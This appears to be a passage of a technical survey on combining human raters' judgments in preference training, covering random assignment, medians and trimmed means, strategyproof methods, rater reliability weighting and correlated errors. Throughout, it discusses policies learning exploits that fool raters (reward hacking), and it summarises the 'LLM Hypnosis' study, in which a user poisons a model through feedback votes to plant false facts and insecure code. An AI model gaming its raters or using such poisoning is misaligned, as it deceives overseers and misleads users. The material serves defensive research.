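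A cap also does not guarantee that the work is spread widely. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy conference where each paper gets one reviewer. One field has three papers and three reviewers, the other has two of each, and every reviewer suits all the papers in their own field equally well. A full shuffle within each field would give each reviewer in the larger field a one-in-three chance at each paper there, without reducing match quality. But the smaller field needs a cap of at least one half, and under that cap standard software tends to return chances of one half in the larger field too. The paper's alternative method gives less credit for each further increase in the same pair's probability, which spreads the assignment more evenly. A cap on raters' shares has the same weakness, because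 20 people who each do 5% of the work satisfy a 5% cap even if 200 are available.

When several raters judge the same item, a developer may also want them to come from different groups. Jecmen and colleagues proved that limiting the chance of arbitrary pairs of reviewers sharing a paper is computationally intractable (NP-hard), but that an efficient method exists if each reviewer belongs to only one group, such as an institution. In the ICLR data, keeping members of the same group of 15 off the same paper did not reduce assignment quality below the level reached with the 50% cap alone. Even with only three large groups, the assignment kept 99.1% of that quality. The test grouped reviewers at random, so quality might fall more with real institutions, whose members often share a specialty.

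*A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem partly by linking the random draws. If two reviewers from the same region each have a 50% chance of getting a paper, independent draws would pick both a quarter of the time. The method links their draws where it can, so that the paper gets exactly one of them. It also discourages assigning past co-authors to the same paper, and it handles more than 20,000 papers and 20,000 reviewers in under 20 minutes. A developer could link draws in the same way for raters who work for the same contractor.

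The peer-review studies show that randomized assignment is practical and cheap, but none of them involved a model in training, so they don't show that it would keep a policy from learning raters' quirks. Randomized assignment also lets developers estimate the effect of other assignments from data they already have. Saveski and colleagues did this by weighting each review by its probability under the other assignment divided by its probability under the real one. Suppose a developer draws each of 100 raters 1% of the time and wants to know what would have happened if ten experienced raters had done half the work. Each of those ten would have had a 5% chance of being drawn, so their comparisons get a weight of 5, and everyone else's get about 0.56. The developer can train a second reward model on the reweighted data without collecting more, provided that everyone in the alternative plan had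 some chance of being drawn in the original one.

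## Medians, trimmed means and other robust rules

Random assignment lets a single rater judge each comparison and relies on errors averaging out over many comparisons. A developer who has several raters score each response can also combine their scores with a rule whose result a few bad scores cannot change much. Statisticians use such rules on data that may contain a few wildly wrong measurements.

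### Six rules and their breakdown points

The mean adds up the scores and divides by the number of raters. A trimmed mean first drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest scores, which for five raters usually means one of each. The median is the middle score, and the minimum is the lowest. A majority vote works on comparisons instead of scores, and the response that more raters prefer wins. The uncertainty-penalized mean lowers the result when raters disagree:

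penalized score = mean − c × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread, and the developer chooses c.

A rule's breakdown point is the largest share of its inputs that can be arbitrarily wrong without moving its output arbitrarily far. A model gains from an exploit only if it raises the score, so the number of raters who must overrate a response to push the result up without limit also matters.

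| Rule | Breakdown point with five raters | Raters needed to push the result up without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | 20% | 2 |
| Median | 40% | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | 5 |
| Penalized mean, c = 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote | 40% | 3 (enough to reverse the verdict) |

With more raters, the breakdown points of the median and the majority vote approach 50%. The minimum has a breakdown point of zero because one harsh rater can lower it, but no rater can raise it alone. If a share p of raters overrate a response by the same amount and the raters would otherwise agree, the penalized mean rises only if p is greater than c²/(1 + c²), which is 20% at c = 0.5, 50% at c = 1 and 80% at c = 2.

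A scale that ends at ten limits how wrong any one score can be. One of five raters can therefore move the mean by at most two points, but Exploit A works with a shift of less than one.

### The rules applied to the three exploits

The honest response scores 6 under every rule that uses scores.

| Rule | Exploit A | Exploit B | Exploit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.4 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.5 | 5.67 | 8 |
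| Median | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Minimum | 5.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Penalized mean, c = 1 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Majority vote against the honest response | loses 1–4 | wins 3–2 | wins 5–0 |

The median stops Exploit A, which fools one rater, but not Exploit B, which fools a bare majority over strong objections. The mean stops B but not A. The median misses B because it ignores how far the two dissenting scores fall below the others.

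The trimmed mean stops both exploits, but it stops Exploit B only because the two objecting raters scored it so low. The rule drops one of their 1s and averages the other with two 8s. If they had each given Exploit B a 3, the trimmed mean would have been 6.33 and the exploit would have won.

The minimum and the penalized mean also stop both exploits, but they can reject good answers too. Suppose four raters give an excellent response a 9, and a fifth, who dislikes its format, gives it a 3. The median is 9, but the minimum is 3 and the penalized mean is 5.4, so under either of those rules the response scores below the honest response at 6. A policy trained this way would learn to avoid anything that even one rater might dislike.

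Robust rules are also less precise than the plain mean when no rater is badly wrong. If raters' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of five scores is about as precise as the mean of three or four.

No rule stops Exploit C, since five identical scores contain no disagreement for a rule to work on.

### Labels, scores or fitted rewards

A developer can apply a robust rule to the raters' choices, to their scores, or to a reward function fitted separately for each rater.

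When raters choose between responses, the rule becomes a majority vote, and the reward model trains on the winner. This exaggerates the pool's existing preferences. Suppose the developer draws five raters at random for each comparison from a large pool, 60% of whom prefer Exploit B to the honest response and 20% of whom prefer Exploit A. The majority then favours Exploit B in 68% of comparisons and Exploit A in 6%. Compared with using a single rater, Exploit B's reward advantage rises from 0.41 to 0.77, and Exploit A's disadvantage grows from 1.39 to 2.79. So voting roughly doubles both the protection against exploits that fool a minority and the reward for those that fool a majority, and it requires five times as many ratings.

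Voting also affects whether raters have a reason to lie. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study people whose preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of a response. They prove that nobody gains by misreporting if a separate vote settles each comparison and an extra vote for a response never counts against it, as in majority voting. They also prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on people as one that picks a rater at random for each question and copies that rater's choice. If raters make no random errors, this gives them no reason to lie either.

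The result from Wojtowicz and colleagues seems to contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that the Borda count can reward false votes. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measure how often a model picks each side of pairs like those it was trained on, whereas RLHF trains a policy toward the highest-scoring response, and a false vote on one pair can change which response that is. An and Du suggest replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always choose the response that beats every other one head to head, if there is one.

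Counting raters without weighing how strongly they feel can still hurt a minority that cares a great deal. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a randomly drawn rater's choices achieve almost none of the satisfaction that the best compromise would. The loss was limited in four datasets of real people's choices, but some of the 2,387 raters from Community Alignment would have been worse off than with a model that chose at random.

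A robust rule for combining scores needs several raters to score the same response on comparable scales, and its result can differ from a vote by the same raters. Suppose three raters give one response scores of 1, 6 and 7, and give another 2, 5 and 8, in the same order. The first response has the higher median, but two of the three raters scored the second higher.

If the developer fits a separate reward function to each rater, several people no longer need to judge the same item, because each function can score any response. The developer can then take the median of the raters' weights on each feature. This method needs many comparisons from each rater, and the medians may not represent any of them. If three raters each care about a different feature and give the other two no weight, every median weight is zero. The combined reward function would then score all responses the same, including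 one that all three raters would love.

### Medians that discourage lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses this last approach against raters who lie to steer the model. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by lying about their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

A simple example shows how averaging fails. Rater 1 cares only about the first of two features and Rater 2 only about the second. Response a has the features (0.5, 0.5) and response b has (0.75, 0). If both raters are honest, response a has a total value of 1 and response b has 0.75, so the policy chooses a. But Rater 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. The reported total for response a then falls to 0.5 and the policy switches to b, which raises Rater 1's true value from 0.5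 to 0.75 and leaves Rater 2 with nothing. The same lie also works against a method that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater. With many raters, a single liar can make the averaged policy almost arbitrarily bad.

Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. For each rater, find the feature weights that make that rater's choices most likely under the Bradley-Terry model. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
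2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights the rater is reporting. More comparisons make it smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of those medians.
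5. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

The method assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the developer has a fixed dataset, and that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. If the weights were also known exactly, the best policy would maximize each feature whose median weight is positive and minimize each feature whose median weight is negative. This would amount to a majority vote on each feature, in which only the sign of a rater's weight counts, so exaggerating its size would achieve nothing. Real features of text are not independent, since an answer can't easily become more thorough without becoming longer.

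Because the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy choices, the guarantee is only approximate. With high probability, the most that rater i can gain by lying is

constant × κ_i × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of comparisons each rater makes, and δ the chance that the bound fails. The factor κ_i is large when rater i's comparisons leave some features nearly untested. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons.

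If raters are honest, the policy falls short of the best one by at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants, logarithms and how well the data cover the features. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from estimating each rater's weights. The second term shrinks to the size of the first only when each rater has made about k³ comparisons, which is 125 for five raters and eight million for 200. This is an upper limit, so the method may do much better in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

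The term √(d/k) also depends on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which happens when raters' weights are spread evenly around the average. But for Exploit B, measured from the honest response, 60% of raters give a weight of +2 and the rest give −5. The median stays at +2 and the average at −0.8 however many raters there are, so the method would use the exploit as much as it could.

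Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without the assumption of independent features, any fully strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the satisfaction that the best policy would provide to k raters, even with unlimited data. The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that involve chance. With three or more possible outcomes, a strategyproof rule must let one voter decide, choose between two fixed outcomes, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Suppose five raters each have a different favourite response, which the others consider worthless, and all five like the same second choice almost as much as their favourite. The second choice would provide a total satisfaction of nearly 5, while a rule that gives one rater their favourite provides about 1.

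### Honest raters who are wrong

This theory is about raters who lie, but raters fooled by an exploit report their opinions honestly. Strategyproofness is therefore of little use against exploits, because it removes the incentive to misreport, and a rater taken in by a confident tone isn't misreporting. Rewarding honesty is of little use for the same reason. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), for example, designs a weighting scheme that gives truthful workers more influence or pay over time. The guarantees on quality don't transfer either, because they define the best policy as the one that raters' own reward functions score highest, and Exploit C is an improvement by that standard.

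Breakdown points do carry over, because they don't depend on why a score is wrong. If fewer than half of the raters misjudge a response, the median stays within the range of the others' scores, whether the mistaken raters are lying, tired or fooled.

But a breakdown point protects the result only while the wrong raters are a minority. The policy adapts to the aggregation rule as a liar would, even though the fooled raters don't. Under a median, it gains nothing by fooling two raters in five, so training favours responses that fool three. A policy that tries many exploits will probably find some that fool most of a small panel, just as it would with a small fixed pool, and it will find more if the raters share weaknesses.

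### Learning from corrupted comparisons

Related research studies how to train on comparisons when some share of them is wrong. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides the methods into those that assume a particular model of the errors, which may be unrealistic, and those that train for the worst case among datasets similar to the training data.

Many tests reverse labels at random. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, and every method it tested did worse as the share rose. Plain DPO was especially sensitive. Random errors are a poor model of an exploit, however, because an exploit reverses the verdict on one kind of response and leaves the others unchanged. If 80% of raters prefer one response and random errors reverse 30% of the labels, the observed preference falls to 62%. That still favors the same response, as it would at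 any random error rate below half.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to this by letting the chance of a reversed label depend on the prompt and the responses. But it is hard to tell which labels are wrong, and the proof by Ferrara and colleagues means that comparisons alone can't identify them when every rater makes the same error.

Other methods allow an adversary to choose the errors. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that up to a fraction ε of the comparisons is corrupt. Their method fits a reward model, drops the fraction ε of comparisons that are least likely under the model, and refits it to the rest, repeating until the fit stops improving. When the data cover some features poorly, it also builds a confidence set around the reward model and chooses the policy with the best worst-case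 performance over that set, which works much like an uncertainty penalty. If the data cover every feature well, the loss is almost proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions it grows with √ε or ε^¼, which at ε = 1% means 0.1 or 0.32 before constants.

This kind of trimming is risky when the majority is wrong. If most raters prefer an exploit, the comparisons in which a rater rejected it will look least likely, so the method would drop the correct labels first.

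Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) choose which comparisons to drop without looking at the labels in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. For the simple policies they analyse, reversing a label changes the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how much the two responses' features differ. Their method, Trim-K, therefore drops the K comparisons whose responses' features differ most, since a false label would do the most damage there. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

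One experiment tested Trim-K with a small policy built on sentence embeddings and 160,000 comparisons drawn from real people's preferences, 30% of them with reversed labels. It measured how far the resulting policy diverged from one trained on clean data. When the reversals hit the comparisons with the largest differences, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack that steered the policy toward a chosen target, a penalty for moving away from the starting point gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered that only to 0.118.

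Dropping 48,000 comparisons also discards many correct ones. With fewer reversed labels, the defence can do more harm than the attack. The developer has to guess K in advance, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low. An exploit may well appear in pairs of responses that are otherwise similar, and Trim-K would keep those pairs.

Throughout this research, the number of errors is assumed to be limited. The defence in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, applies when ratings arrive during training. It raises the estimated rewards to keep the policy exploring, by an amount that depends on how many labels the attacker can change. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also gives the learner a limit on the number of reversed labels. It allows only one label per item, so the learner cannot check a suspicious answer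 by asking again. With honest raters there is no such limit, because the number of errors depends on what the policy learns to write.

### How few votes one user needs

A few wrong votes can matter if nobody else votes on the same subject. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who can only write prompts and vote on the replies. The user tells the model to flip a coin and give either a true or a false statement, then votes for the false one. One invented fact was that an animal called a "wag" lives in Africa. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples with KTO, the method that Williams and colleagues used. A tenth of the examples came from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary preference dataset.

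Before the attack, the model picked the false statement about the invented creatures in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the question itself to the prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

For false financial news, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of examples the attacker supplied, not their share of the data. About 100 were enough for a statistically significant effect. When 10,000 ordinary examples diluted the attacker's 100, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained on no false examples. The researchers argue that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the false votes because it is about other subjects.

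The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, the false facts and headlines did not appear in its answers even when the attacker supplied 40% of the examples. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, 16% of answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was easier to teach, probably because the model already knew how to write it, and appeared in 60% of answers after the standard attack. The effect was also smaller with DPO, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The researchers did not test commercial systems, which may filter users' feedback.

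An honest user who asks about an obscure hobby and votes for answers that repeat a popular myth could have a similar effect, because that user may supply nearly all the feedback on the subject.

Robust rules don't help in either case if only one person judged the response, because the median of one score is that score. The attacker cast nearly 100% of the votes on the false headline but only about 1% of the votes in the whole dataset, and a cap on each user's share would not have caught 100 votes among 10,000. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues might do better in principle, since other raters' confidence sets would be wide for features they had never judged, and optimizing for the worst case would then discourage the policy from relying on those features. A simpler remedy is to have two other people judge the same replies, so that a majority vote rejects the falsehood if both recognize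 it.

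## Weighting raters by demonstrated accuracy

Medians, trimmed means and majority votes treat every rater alike. If some raters are right more often than others, a developer can get better labels by giving the more accurate raters' votes more weight. The developer must first estimate each rater's accuracy, either from test questions with known answers or from how often the raters agree with one another. Both methods require the separate record of who rated what.

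### Gold items

A gold item is a comparison whose right answer the developer already knows. The developer mixes gold items into the ordinary work and estimates each rater's accuracy from the share they answer correctly. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, call this the default on many crowdwork platforms. They add that many tasks have no gold items, and that paying raters to answer gold items is inefficient.

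The estimates are also imprecise. A rater whose true accuracy is 60% will usually score between 50% and 70% on 100 gold items, so a developer could mistake that rater for someone guessing at random. Gold items also tend to be easy, because the right answer has to be beyond dispute. The gold items in FaceAge, a public dataset in which raters picked the older of two people from photographs, were pairs with a large age gap. Raters who fail such items are probably clicking at random, but passing them reveals little about how well someone judges two people of similar age.

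### The Dawid-Skene procedure

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' accuracy without known answers, using the labels that several of them gave the same items. It starts from a provisional answer to each item, often the majority's. It then estimates each rater's error rates as if the provisional answers were correct, and uses those error rates to work out how likely each answer is to be right. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

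Suppose Ann, Bea and Carl judge the same 100 comparisons. If the majority is always right, Ann is right 87 times and Bea and Carl 79 times each. The odds that Ann is right are 87 to 13, or 6.69 to 1, and the odds for Bea and Carl are 3.76 to 1 each. Where Ann disagrees with the other two, the odds that they are right are 3.76 × 3.76 / 6.69, or about 2.1 to 1.

| | Comparisons | Chance that the majority is right |
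|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 | 99% |
| Bea alone disagrees | 21 | 87% |
| Carl alone disagrees | 21 | 87% |
| Ann alone disagrees | 13 | 68% |

The next round counts these chances as partial credit, so Ann gets 0.32 of a correct answer for each of the 13 comparisons on which she disagreed with both others. Her estimated accuracy becomes 85%, while Bea's and Carl's drop to 74%, which widens her lead from 8 points to 11. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at 90% for Ann and 70% for the others, which would produce exactly these counts if the three made independent errors. At those accuracies, Ann has a 62% chance of being right when she disagrees with both others, so the procedure picks her answer over the majority's on all 13 comparisons.

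The full version also allows for different kinds of error:

P(true label of item i is t) is proportional to π_t × C_1(t, y_i1) × C_2(t, y_i2) × …

Here π_t is the share of items whose true label is t, y_ij is the label that rater j gave to item i, and C_j(t, k) is the probability that rater j gives label k when the true label is t. This table can capture habits such as calling too many pairs a tie. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the procedure when raters have different error patterns. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates how hard each item is, so that a mistake on a hard item counts less against the rater.

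Developers can combine the procedure with gold items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) initialized the procedure with 400 human-labeled items, then used it to merge the labels of two language models.

The procedure needs several raters to judge the same item, but *Users as Annotators* points out that preference data from chat users often lacks this overlap. Raters who judge different pairs can still be linked by fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices. Shejole and colleagues do this with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that has a number β_j for each rater, which they estimate together with the scores. β_j can be as low as −1, for a rater who reverses every answer.

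On about 250,000 real comparisons from FaceAge, their method put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, and the plain formula 79.0%. The gain may be small because the gold items had already been used to remove the worst raters. The researchers also added simulated raters, up to 44% of the pool, who guessed, always picked the same side or lied. The plain formula then did much worse, while their method held up well.

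### Log-odds weights

Suppose that before anyone votes, either of two responses is equally likely to be the better one. A rater who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of their choice by p/(1 − p). If raters' errors are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add up. The most accurate rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

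A rater who guesses at random has a weight of 0, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other response. A rater who is never wrong has unlimited weight, so someone who got 20 out of 20 gold items right would overrule everybody. To avoid this, a developer can add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record, which lowers this rater's estimated accuracy to 95% and their weight to 3.04.

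In the five-rater example, suppose that Rater 1 is right on 90% of ordinary comparisons and the others are each right on 60%. Rater 1's weight is 2.20, and the others' weights are about 0.41 each, or 1.62 in total. Rater 1 outweighs the other four combined and so decides every comparison, which raises accuracy from 78.6% under a majority vote to 90%.

But Exploit A fools only Rater 1. It loses a majority vote to the honest response by four to one, but wins the weighted vote every time, by 2.20 to 1.62. Weighting has made the labels more accurate, but the policy now needs to fool only Rater 1 to win.

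This would be slow to show up in overall accuracy. If Exploit A appeared in 5% of comparisons and the other four raters always rejected it, the weighted vote would still be right 85.5% of the time and the majority vote 79.7%. The majority vote would become more accurate only once the exploit appeared in more than about 10% of comparisons, and by then the policy would probably have learned it well.

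### Capping the weights

A developer can limit how much any one rater's vote counts. With these five raters, Rater 1's weight affects the result only by changing how many of the others are needed to overrule Rater 1. The last column is for the case where each of the others independently rejects Exploit A 90% of the time.

| Rater 1's weight | Others needed to overrule Rater 1 | Accuracy on ordinary comparisons | How often Exploit A wins |
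|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.62 | Impossible | 90% | 100% |
| 0.81 to 1.62 | All four | 89% | 34% |
| Below 0.81 | Three | 78.6% | 5% |

Lowering Rater 1's weight to 1.5 reduces accuracy by one point, and the exploit no longer wins every time. Stronger protection reduces accuracy much more, because it requires a weight below 0.81, where the weighted vote becomes a majority vote. A larger panel would offer more options between these two.

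*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) caps each rater's influence in reward model training. The method learns a trust value for each rater and passes it through a function that levels off, so reliable raters end up with similar influence.

### Reliability estimates in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid-Skene procedure to human judgments of 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2, both public datasets. They dropped the comparisons that the procedure labeled as ties and trained with DPO on the rest, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agreed. In the version they preferred, unanimous comparisons had a weight of 0.88 and evenly split ones 0.5.

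The baseline was DPO trained on labels that counted all raters equally. With MultiPref and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Language models judge both benchmarks. The results were less consistent for a Qwen model, whose Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO. With SimPO, a related training method, the same model gained 7 points on AlpacaEval 2.

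Some of the improvement probably came from discarding contested comparisons. The share labeled as ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref. When the researchers instead dropped the comparisons that raters felt least sure about, the Arena-Hard score rose to 45.2%, about half the full gain. Removing the reliability estimates and keeping only the weights for agreement left the scores close to plain DPO's, so the estimates seem to matter.

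These results are less informative about individual people. Most raters with very low scores had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 does not record who judged what, so Huang and colleagues treated each judgment's position in the list as if it identified a person.

Other methods judge raters by their agreement with the model being trained. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability for each rater in MultiPref and reduces the influence of those who consistently disagree with the model's evolving preferences. Once the model favors an exploit, the raters who reject it look unreliable. Dropping the comparisons to which a reward model assigns the lowest probability has the same weakness.

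*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) weights each comparison instead of each rater. A comparison with a weight of 1 trains the model as in ordinary DPO, one with a weight of ½ has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 counts as if the rater had made the opposite choice. Comparisons that match the model's ranking of the two responses keep their full weight, and those that strongly conflict with it lose some or all of their weight.

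A test of this method used 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model, with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed at random. A reward model compared the trained models' answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 46% to 35% as the share of reversed labels grew, while the new method's stayed between 53% and 55%. An earlier method did equally well.

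Exploits do not reverse labels at random, though. In one set of simulations, Luo and colleagues made the chance of a reversal depend on a feature of the responses unrelated to their quality. The error in the direction of the learned preference was 0.59 for plain DPO, 0.57 for their method, and 0.15 for a model fitted to the correct labels.

They also prove a limit on what can be learned from one judgment. Suppose a label is equally likely to be reversed or not. A developer who knew the true rewards would still be wrong about which it was 27% of the time when the reward gap was 1, and 5% of the time when it was 3. Only repeated judgments, by the same rater or by others, can overcome this limit.

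### Consistency scores

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of how well raters agree with themselves: whether a rater gives the same item the same score at different times, whether rewording the item changes the score, whether the order of presentation matters, and whether the rater takes a similar position on related items. They suggest excluding or giving less weight to responses that seem to come from people with no real preference.

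They applied some of these tests to existing data from real people. In PRISM, when the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the same person's scores for similar prompts differed by that much in 36% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

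Raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Their demographics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers would have to measure it directly. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether giving consistent raters more weight improves a reward model.

A small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar problem. Ten people repeated their comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier answers, and favored the same response in 68% of 75 cases. If everyone has a settled preference and each choice independently matches it with the same probability, that probability is 80%. Slight preferences were the least stable, so the researchers used only strong ones to test their models.

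A consistent rater can still be wrong. Someone who always prefers the longer answer would pass all of these tests. So would someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", as Ghafouri and colleagues note.

### Shared errors that look like accuracy

A method that estimates accuracy from agreement will reward people for making the same mistakes as everyone else. Suppose that each of the five raters is right 80% of the time on ordinary comparisons, and that Exploit B appears in the other 30% of the work. It always fools Raters 1 to 3 and never fools Raters 4 and 5. The first round of the Dawid-Skene procedure, starting from the majority's answers, gives these estimates:

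| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 to 3 | 56% | 87% | 1.90 |
| Raters 4 and 5 | 86% | 57% | 0.28 |

The procedure has almost exactly swapped the two groups, and a second round lowers Raters 4 and 5 to about 52%. Under a simple majority vote, those two could get the exploit rejected by persuading one other rater, but with these weights one more vote would not be enough.

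Hosseini and colleagues observed the same reversal with simulated raters. When three raters were reliable and one always gave the opposite answer, their method learned the right reward in all 200 runs. With three contrary raters and one reliable one, it learned the wrong reward in all 200, because it treated the contrary raters as reliable and inverted the reliable one's answers. Across every mixture of ten raters, it almost always succeeded if reliable raters outnumbered contrary ones and failed if they did not. Panels of language models are especially vulnerable to this because their errors are strongly correlated.

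### Gold items for a changing policy

Gold items avoid the conformity problem because their answers come from outside the rater pool. But gold items written before training are unlikely to contain exploits that the policy learns later. Rater 1 could keep scoring 90% on the old items while approving every response that used Exploit A.

The remedy is to keep making new gold items from the policy's latest responses. Someone with more time, expertise or access to sources than the raters must determine the correct answers, because a checker who shares the raters' weakness will put the same error into the gold items.

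New gold items may not be enough if the developer looks only at each rater's overall score. Suppose 5% of the new items contain Exploit A, and Rater 1 misjudges all of them but is right on 90% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 85.5%. Rater 1's weight drops from 2.20 to 1.77, which is still more than the other four raters' combined weight, so the exploit succeeds.

Measuring accuracy separately for each topic or kind of response would expose the failure, but leaves few gold items in each category. With 100 items spread over ten topics, the estimate for a rater who is right 60% of the time has a standard error of about 15 points. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which collected people's comparisons of emotional content, estimates a separate reliability for each rater on each dimension of emotion. To keep estimates based on few comparisons from being too extreme, it starts each one as if the rater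 had already given roughly ten answers, nine of them right.

If Rater 1 failed all five gold items with Exploit A, that starting assumption would put the estimate for this category at 9 out of 15, or 60%. Rater 1's weight there would fall to 0.41, no more than anyone else's, and the exploit would lose. This works only if the developer chooses a category that matches the exploit. If the categories are subjects such as medicine and law, and the exploit is a confident tone, the failures will be spread thinly across all the categories and each rater's score will again look fine.

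### Questions without a settled answer

Every estimate of a rater's accuracy assumes that one response really is better. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careful people agree on open questions such as how to improve the education system. They recruited four computer science students interested in language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared pairs of answers on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style.

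The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 100 when they agree completely. Across four pairs of models and five qualities, kappa ranged from −12 to 27 and was mostly below 12. Agreement was low even when one model was much stronger than the other.

If there is a right answer, and raters choose between two options with equal accuracy p and independent errors, kappa is about 100 × (2p − 1)². A kappa of 5 could therefore mean that each rater is right about 61% of the time. It could also mean that there is no right answer and the raters' tastes overlap slightly. Agreement data can't distinguish these possibilities. Zhao and colleagues conclude that filtering out raters who disagree with the rest may not work for such questions, because careless raters and thoughtful ones with different views look the same. They suggest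 comparing raters' overall rankings of models, which tend to agree more than their judgments of single examples.

Weighting raters by agreement on these questions will favor those with common tastes. Equal weights lose little accuracy here. A rater who is right 61% of the time has a log-odds weight of only 0.45, and if nobody on a panel is much more accurate than that, giving anyone extra votes isn't worth the risk that the policy learns to please that one person.

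## How much error pooling can remove

Averaging, voting and weighting all pool several judgments into one. Pooling cancels only rater-specific errors, so adding raters can reduce error only so far. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this limit means when a model searches for responses that its raters overrate. Their raters are language models, but the same algebra applies to people.

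### The variance of a pooled error

Suppose J raters score a response and the developer averages their scores. Each rater's error averages zero over the responses and has variance σ², which is its average squared size. The correlation between two raters' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each error is the sum of a part all raters share and a part specific to that rater, ρ is the shared part's fraction of the variance.

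The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here that means J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by J² gives the variance of the mean:

v = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The term 1/J shrinks as the pool grows, but the other term approaches ρ, so v never falls below ρσ².

J independent raters would have a pooled variance of σ²/J. Setting this equal to v shows how many independent raters would be as precise as the actual pool, which is the effective number of raters:

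effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 4 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.25, going from five raters to twenty costs four times as much and adds one effective rater. Halving the correlation would help almost as much, since five raters at ρ = 0.125 count as 3.3 effective raters.

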